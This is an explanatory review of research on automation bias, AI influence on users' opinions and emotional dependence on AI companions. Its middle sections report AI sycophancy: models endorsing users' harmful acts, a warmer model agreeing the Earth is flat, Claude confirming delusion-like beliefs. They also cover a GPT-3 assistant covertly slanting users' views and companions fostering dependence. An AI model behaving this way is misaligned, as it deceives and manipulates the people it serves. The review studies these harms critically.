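Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey described complacency as a tendency to rely on automated advice, and automation bias as adopting that advice without checking it independently. They explained both by how people divide their limited attention. A nurse who stops looking at a heart monitor because its alarm has always worked is complacent even when nothing goes wrong, but she makes an omission error only if the alarm fails.

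The nurse's trust in her alarm may also be justified. Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants, so whether she is biased depends on how reliable the alarm is. The opposite mistake, which they call algorithm aversion, is discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave up simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than a human adviser. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often have this effect too, so a nurse whose alarm goes off every ten minutes for no reason may switch it off.

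### Early experiments with automated aids

Much of the early research concerned aviation. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students completed eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or marker needed a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

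| Events | Number | Average correct responses with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked properly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, so they did better overall with it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) give a different impression of such an experiment in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, where they write that people without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. In the figures for NASA, this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

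The students obeyed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Researchers then found similar errors in other fields. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review, which mainly covered systems that help doctors make decisions, found that wrong advice led to commission errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, the review found that how often this happens depends partly on how a system presents its advice and how much effort it takes to check. Chatbots may make these errors more common because they present advice in fluent prose with an explanation, which makes it more credible.

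### How to measure it

Two simple measures are the share of wrong advice a person accepts and the share of right advice they reject. Both are needed because someone who rejected all advice would never accept wrong advice but would be useless as a partner to the AI.

Suppose an insurance clerk has to decide whether each of 100 claims is valid. He gets 80 right on his own, and an AI system gets 90 right. When he works with the system, he accepts 95 per cent of its correct advice and 70 per cent of its incorrect advice.

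| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clerk accepts the advice | 85.5 | 7 | 92.5 |
| Clerk rejects the advice | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Clerk decides correctly | 85.5 | 3 | 88.5 |

Because there are only two possible answers, he is right whenever he rejects wrong advice. Although he accepts most of the AI's mistakes, he gets 88.5 claims right with its help, 8.5 more than he gets alone and 1.5 fewer than the AI gets alone.

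Measuring the harm from the bias also requires knowing how he would have decided without the AI. If he is equally good at judging all claims, he would have got eight of the ten claims in the "wrong advice" column right by himself, so the AI caused five additional mistakes. But claims that confuse an AI may also confuse people. If he would have got only four right by himself, the AI caused only one additional mistake. An experiment without an unaided group therefore can't separate mistakes caused by the advice from those people would have made anyway.

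The clerk's result is typical. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, note that people working with AI usually do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the clerk would have to catch more than 4.5 of its mistakes, because he rejects 4.5 of its correct answers.

### The experiment with 2,784 participants

Bengio and colleagues include one experiment on automation bias in their key information box. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. A statement above each table gave a company's emissions for a certain year, "according to the AI", and the worker had to mark the statement correct or incorrect.

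The researchers, not an AI, wrote the statements, but they modelled the mistakes on those that language models had made in the same task. The experiment therefore concerns general-purpose AI only indirectly. It does show how people treat suggestions they believe come from an AI.

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a statement as wrong, while the others only had to click. The first three statements were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10 per cent. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong statement.

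Bengio and colleagues report that workers who had to enter a figure accepted more wrong statements. But these workers also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent compared with 66 per cent). After adjusting for age, sex and other factors, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The extra effort made people less willing to object, whether or not the objection would have been right. A reader of the box would probably assume that the extra effort made their work worse.

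The box also states that people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its errors. This is accurate, but the word "randomised" in the same sentence applies only to the extra effort, not to people's attitudes. Beck and colleagues had attitude data for only 1,230 participants, who had answered six questions about AI a week earlier. The sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct statements. They may have differed from the enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables.

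The bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did the first three statements. The second result is in tension with Bengio and colleagues' claim later in the section that early interactions with a system "strongly shape later behaviour". They cite other research for this claim and do not mention that there was no such effect in their main example.

Some of what looks like bias in this experiment was probably ignorance of accounting rules. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as transposed digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the rules. Because no group worked from the tables alone, we can't tell how many of the items requiring that knowledge workers would have got wrong anyway.

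### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
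|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the X-rays when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that exaggerated the danger, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests. Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so part of each gap could be due to harder X-rays.

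Another mammography experiment shows how an omission error can occur. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists typically detected 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI had wrongly given the all-clear. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have missed many of them because they didn't look properly, rather than because they saw something suspicious and deferred to the AI.

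The systems in these two experiments, like the colonoscopy aid, each do one job. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested general-purpose AI. In the experiment, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They received recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically.

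Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where neither received errors, the flawed-advice group scored about 28 points lower on average on the other three. The trial did not test whether the course helped, because it included no untrained doctors, or whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT, because everyone had it.

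### Aircraft and national security

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is most prone to automation bias in military decisions. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an imaginary AI algorithm or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The algorithm only identified aircraft, so this study too is evidence about narrow AI.

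People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the recommendation came from the AI, they did so an estimated 20 per cent of the time if they had the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent if they had somewhat more, and 16 per cent if they had the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among the knowledgeable.

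The curve is suggestive, but the main outcome counts every change of answer, including sensible switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. The most knowledgeable people may have changed their answers less because they spotted bad advice or because they ignored good advice, and these rates don't show which. The top end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions on AI fully right.

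A more convincing result is that people were more likely to defer when the picture was harder, and less likely if they had done well in the practice rounds. Those who had reason to doubt themselves relied more on help, which is often reasonable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, reports that time pressure has a less consistent effect across studies.

### Experiments from 2026

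Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people immediately say that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. In three experiments, 1,372 participants could ask a chatbot such questions, and the researchers sometimes made it answer wrongly.

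People's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with the chatbot than without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence.

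*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) notes that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the 25-point gain from right answers and the 15-point loss from wrong ones would average out to a five-point gain. Calling this "surrender" obscures the possibility that the chatbot helped on balance, because people deferred to it more when it was right.

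Anthis and colleagues studied how people respond to errors they have seen. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then said how much they would pay for a chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. On average, they offered 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

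Participants learned from the tool's errors, but not much. If each success earns 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25 cents. The value falls by 20 cents, but participants' offers fell by only six. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, which would explain low offers for the good one. Even so, their reliance depended much less on the tool's record than it should have.

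### Remedies

Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed outside AI. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel that way anyway. It is harder for an employer to make employees feel accountable than to hold them accountable. The policy could even backfire if employees who must explain every mistake decide it is safer to follow the AI and blame it afterwards.

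Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "verify" to each of the aid's instructions didn't help either. Explaining automation bias to people beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas when the aid gives no warning, they have to keep watching everything.

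Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one version, people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing a simulated AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

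Taken together, these versions reduced overreliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The measures also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the people who most need help may benefit least. A wait of 30 seconds would also add 50 minutes to the insurance clerk's 100 claims, and if he had to decide each one first, the AI would save him hardly any work.

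Bengio and colleagues also suggest giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that this could mean showing the probability of each output. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with several other designs, including one in which the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was uncertain, and people still relied on it too much. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, and even underestimated its accuracy. But as with the singer's diagnostic system, they couldn't tell from an overall error rate which advice was wrong.

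Explanations might supply that information, but they can also increase overreliance by making a system look competent. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations helped when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. If a chatbot tells a lawyer that a contract allows early termination, it can quote the clause, and she can look it up in seconds. But no explanation would make it easy for her to check a prediction that a judge will rule for her client. AI systems designed to make answers quick to check would take up little of users' time and would probably annoy them less than a compulsory wait.

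Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly plants mistakes in an AI's advice and records who notices. They compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. A hospital might alter an AI's draft reply to a patient so that it recommends the wrong medicine, then stop the email if the doctor approves it. Doctors who miss the mistake would first get a warning, then a training course if they kept failing drills.

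No trial has tested the proposal, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge its risks. An investigator might not stop the email in time. Staff who expect a trick may become anxious, reject good advice, or turn to AI systems that their employer doesn't monitor. In some settings, such as nuclear command, a drill would be safe only in a separate training environment.

A drill that uses only planted errors also doesn't test whether staff accept correct advice, so someone who distrusts all AI advice would pass every time. Nor does missing an error prove that someone is over-reliant. Hunter and colleagues define people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem that they would have solved better alone, whereas a student doctor who misses a planted error may simply not know the answer. An organisation could deal with both problems by mixing planted errors with correct advice and giving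 staff similar cases to solve without AI, but this would take up more of their time.

### When deference is reasonable

All these remedies assume that people defer too much, which may stop being true as AI systems improve. Shaw and Nave accept that "cognitive surrender" is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is statistically better than its user could give better results.

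The insurance clerk's figures support this. Suppose a new AI gets 99 of the 100 claims right and he keeps his old habits. He rejects five per cent of its right advice, so he gets about five of those claims wrong, and he has only one AI mistake to catch. He now gets about 94 claims right, which is more than before but five fewer than if he had accepted all of the AI's advice. Unless he becomes much less willing to overrule the AI, his employer would get more accurate decisions by leaving him out.

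The experiments say little about such a system, because their designers made the advice wrong far more often.

| Study | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong | General-purpose AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Automated flight aid | 12 of 100 events, including six missed | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Supposed mammography AI | 12 of 40 | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Imaginary algorithm or analyst | About half | No |
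| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | 3 of 6 | Yes |
| Shaw and Nave | Chatbot with planted errors | About half | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | Researchers posing as an AI | 4 of 7 | Only simulated |

Planting many errors is a sensible way to observe how people handle them, but it makes the overall damage look larger than it would be with a more accurate system. However, people could well accept a larger share of wrong advice when errors are rare, because someone who has seen 500 good answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

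Some mistakes are also much worse than others, so accuracy is not the only thing that matters. For example, an AI might clear 100 breast X-rays and be wrong about one of them. A radiologist who checks its work calls back five healthy women for another test and has an even chance of finding the missed cancer. She makes the results less accurate, because she adds five errors and removes, on average, half of one. But over many such batches, she finds one cancer for every ten healthy women she calls back, and many women would think that worthwhile.

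An AI with high average accuracy can also be unreliable on particular kinds of task. Anthis and colleagues describe the "jagged frontier" of AI, meaning that it can fail at tasks people find easy while doing superhuman work on hard ones. If someone has found that the clerk's AI makes nearly all its mistakes on handwritten claims, he should check those and accept the rest.

Checking an AI's output takes people who can still judge a claim without its help. If deskilling leaves no such people, reasonable deference can turn into passive loss of control. Ordinary use gives little warning of this. If a hospital's AI misses one cancer in every 1,000 X-rays, the hospital would have to follow many thousands of patients, or deliberately insert errors, to learn whether its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

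## AI's influence on users' opinions and information

Researchers who study automation bias can count mistakes when a question has a checkable answer, such as whether an X-ray shows cancer. Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot have no such answer. Suppose a woman is deciding how to vote on a plan to close her high street to cars. A chatbot might keep suggesting arguments in favour as it helps her write to the local paper, tell her that whatever she already thinks is sensible, or leave out the part about buses when it summarises the council's 80-page report. Nobody could mark her eventual opinion as wrong, but it may be less her own, which makes this a question of authenticity.

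### The co-writing experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a slanted writing assistant changes its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit that asked whether social media is good for society.

About a third of the participants wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when it helped about half of these people, and that it is bad when it helped the rest. Afterwards, 500 other people judged the opinion in each sentence, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

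People who wrote alone argued in 28 per cent of their sentences that social media is good, and in 38 per cent that it is bad. People were about twice as likely to argue for a side when their assistant favoured it. Their own views also shifted, though less. In the survey, 45 per cent of those who had an assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

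Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant could have affected their memory.

Laziness explains only part of the effect on the text. People who finished in under 160 seconds were affected most, but the slant also appeared in the writing of those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves. Good arguments in the suggestions don't seem to be the whole explanation either, because the slant was present from the first sentence and didn't grow as people read more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they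 have just written, but they could not establish this.

The experiment covered one topic in a single session, and the researchers deliberately made the slant strong. They thought the change in opinion was probably short-lived. Most chatbots have a weaker slant, but people use them far more often, and the experiment can't show whether their overall effect on opinions is larger or smaller.

Bengio and colleagues discuss this result under automation bias, as a similar pattern in everyday use, but it doesn't fit well there. Automation bias involves discounting information that contradicts the system, and these writers had no such information in front of them. Hurried writers who accepted sentences to save typing do resemble the workers who left wrong figures uncorrected. But a careful writer who weighed every suggestion could still have ended up with a lopsided view, because the assistant mostly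 gave her arguments for one side.

The label matters because it suggests the wrong remedies. A hospital can plant a wrong dose in an AI's advice to test whether the doctor catches it, but a reasonable argument for social media isn't an error to catch. An assistant that offered arguments for both sides might do more good, though Jakesch and colleagues didn't test one. The result fits better in the report's passage on information or its earlier section on manipulation, although a model can have a slant that nobody intended.

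### Sycophancy and quarrels

A chatbot can also do harm without changing a user's opinion. Sycophancy, or flattering a user's views at the expense of accuracy, is easy to spot when a user writes that he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studies a less obvious kind, in which a model approves of the user's own behaviour. If a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, the model might reply that he did what was right for him. This contradicts what he wrote, but it may be what he hoped to hear.

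They first tested 11 models, partly on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Random answers would produce about the same figure, so this result alone doesn't prove flattery. But the models were also given statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and when they took a clear position, they endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases.

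Three randomised experiments then measured how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had already reported two of the three experiments in an October 2025 preprint. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves, on a seven-point scale, after approval than after disapproval.

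| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to mend the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects significantly. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated the approving replies as better and were about 13 per cent more willing to come back for similar advice.

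The main weakness is that nobody received neutral advice, so the experiments can't show how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chat, people rated how right they were at roughly 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have chosen 5.2 without any chatbot, the criticism caused the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral baseline was hard to create, because people often read neutral replies as approval.

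A chatbot that criticises users can also mislead them. Some of the people in the live chat may have done nothing wrong, and a critical chatbot could have persuaded them that they had. The researchers measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Flattery can undermine the authenticity of people's opinions even when it leaves those opinions unchanged. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel often wants to know whether she is wrong. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and participants frequently called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest". Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial verdict has been deceived about the grounds for her opinion.

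### Warmer models and wrong answers

Developers can accidentally increase sycophancy when they try to make a chatbot friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told an AI to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. They trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then compared these warm models with the originals on questions about medicine, trivia, common myths and conspiracy theories.

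On plain questions, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points makes the typical loss sound larger than it was. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model replied, "You're right".

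To test whether warmth caused the drop in accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

Later research suggests that the finding doesn't hold equally for all models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which 13 small models played characters who varied in agreeableness. Playing more agreeable characters made Llama 3.1 8B (2024) much more sycophantic, but had less effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B (2025). Two models are too few to show that newer ones are generally better.

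*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) also questions the cause, attributing much of the lost accuracy to the training conversations. These came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. Training on such material can weaken what a model learned from its developers, whatever the tone. The cold models are evidence against this explanation, since they were trained on the same conversations and did well, but their replies had been made more direct as well as less friendly. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* still found that rewarding a model for empathy weakened its factual recall. Some models therefore do seem to lose accuracy as they become warmer, but how much they lose depends on the model and the training method.

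The evidence is more limited for the chatbots people use now. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its models to the next but had not disappeared.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often people encounter this kind of influence in daily life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write the 2026 report, but the study came out too late to be included.

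The researchers call people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't match their values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped and summarised similar conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

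| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that there is a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

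The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600, the user had done something that didn't match their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something later seldom return to the chat to say so.

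However, the ratings could contain false alarms. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" case rated "severe" would still fall within that margin. Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate could account for many of them. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, 750 of the roughly 1,150 cases it found, or nearly two thirds, would be false alarms.

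Claude more often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, including some beliefs that resembled delusions, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users also tended to ask for this influence, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?". In ordinary manipulation, by contrast, someone else starts with a goal and steers the victim towards it.

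In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who seemed to have acted against their values gave a thumbs-up less often than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people prefer approving replies, so a developer who trains a chatbot on user ratings may reward the wrong answers. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who choose to rate conversations may also have changed.

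### Clearer information and new errors

In a short passage on information environments, the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists clearer explanations of medicine, public health and science, and more constructive discussions of divisive topics, as benefits of AI. It also warns about subtle errors and sycophantic answers, but gives no figures for the benefits or the risks.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments examined personal rather than political disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received a critical reply from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an approving one. An AI that disagrees with users may therefore help them make peace. But the experiments had no group that received no advice, so some or all of the difference could be because flattery made people less likely to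 apologise.

Making a medical text clearer can make an error in it more dangerous. Suppose 100 patients each get a leaflet about a new drug, and 50 understand the dose. A chatbot then rewrites the leaflet separately for each patient, and 80 understand their version, but five versions give the wrong dose. If those five patients understand their leaflets at the same rate as the others, 76 people now know the right dose and four have understood a wrong one. The chatbot has helped far more patients than it has misled, but the four may be worse off than if they had been confused and asked a pharmacist. A hospital that asked patients only whether the leaflet was clear would not identify those four.

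## Emotional dependence on AI companions

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) lists Replika and Character.AI among popular AI companions, which are chatbots designed to engage users emotionally. Replika launched in 2017, and its maker advertises it as a friend who never judges. Character.AI lets people talk to simulated public figures, fictional characters or characters they invent.

Bengio and colleagues write that some AI companions have tens of millions of active users, but counts of registered and active users can differ widely. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024), one of the sources for that statement, reports that Replika has more than 30 million registered users, while *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.5 million active ones. Many people evidently try such an app and then stop using it.

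De Freitas and colleagues distinguish companions from assistants such as ChatGPT. But people also grow fond of assistants, sometimes after first using them for work. Much of the evidence in this field comes from studies of ChatGPT.

### What counts as dependence

Bengio and colleagues use "emotional dependence" to mean an intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. A widower who talks to a companion app for an hour every evening is a frequent user. If he opens it whenever he is upset, he also relies on it for support, and if he would miss its character, he is attached to it, but none of this necessarily makes him dependent. He would fit this description if he panicked when the app was down, cancelled lunch with his daughter so as not to leave the character alone, and kept going back although the conversations made him miserable.

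People who depend emotionally on a chatbot may put its supposed needs before their own, which psychologists call role-taking. They may worry that the chatbot will feel abandoned, for example, while someone who can't stop playing a video game doesn't worry about this. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) argues that role-taking distinguishes emotional dependence on a chatbot from other dependence on technology.

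*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. The participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Why dependence bears on autonomy

Dependence threatens self-regulation, which is part of competence in the 2026 report's scheme. If the widower resolves every morning to see more of his daughter but can't put the phone down every evening, he has a goal of his own that he cannot carry out. Submission adds a further problem, because he may start to arrange his days around what the character seems to want, and its apparent wishes come from software run by a company that may profit from keeping him talking.

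Bengio and colleagues worry that AI companions could influence people's beliefs or social surroundings in ways that unduly limit independent decisions. Their point that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy may apply to companions too, although they note that it is contested whether talking to software counts as a relationship. Even if it doesn't, an app might help a widower rehearse a difficult phone call to an old friend, which he then makes.

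Most of the research measures loneliness, which could fall even as the widower's dependence deepened.

### Surveying people who already use companions

Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 adults, nearly all in the United States, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika were the most popular. Curiosity about the technology made up 31 per cent of the reasons for starting, entertainment 26 per cent and companionship 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe these as shares of participants, but their chart shows shares of all responses, so if participants gave several reasons each, more than 12 per cent of participants wanted companionship.

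People who had longer chatbot sessions were slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, so session length would account for about 1 per cent of the differences in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly linked to loneliness, and neither was session length once Liu and colleagues controlled for personality and social circle. Having few friends and relatives to turn to, or a tendency to worry, predicted loneliness far better than chatbot use did.

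They then sorted the participants into seven profiles. About 18 per cent were "fulfilled dependent users", who had long sessions and signs of problematic use, such as a loss of control, but were less lonely than average. Another 14 per cent, the "lonely moderate users", had similarly high scores for problematic use but were very lonely.

However, the profiles are weakly supported. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, they scored −0.04, so the average participant was about as close to another group as to their own. Liu and colleagues also questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the lonely users were lonely before they installed an AI companion.

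### Replika users on Reddit

Laestadius and colleagues looked for harm by searching a Reddit forum about Replika for posts containing words such as "lonely", "depressed" or "therapist". They analysed 582 posts written between 2017 and 2021. Harmful or negative experiences appeared in 218 posts, positive ones appeared in 144, and some posts contained both.

Those numbers are weak evidence about Replika users in general, because most users don't post on Reddit and a search for words about mental distress will find distressed people. The posts are more useful for showing how dependence can develop. People came to Replika in need of support, and it gave them some. It also talked as if it had feelings and needs, which made some users feel responsible for it.

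Some users who had become dependent on Replika were hurt by an inappropriate reply at a bad moment, or felt burdened by the character's demands. Others were distressed when the company changed the chatbot's features or role.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 3 million real conversations with 25 automated classifiers. Each classifier is a language model that checks a conversation for a particular feature, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey".

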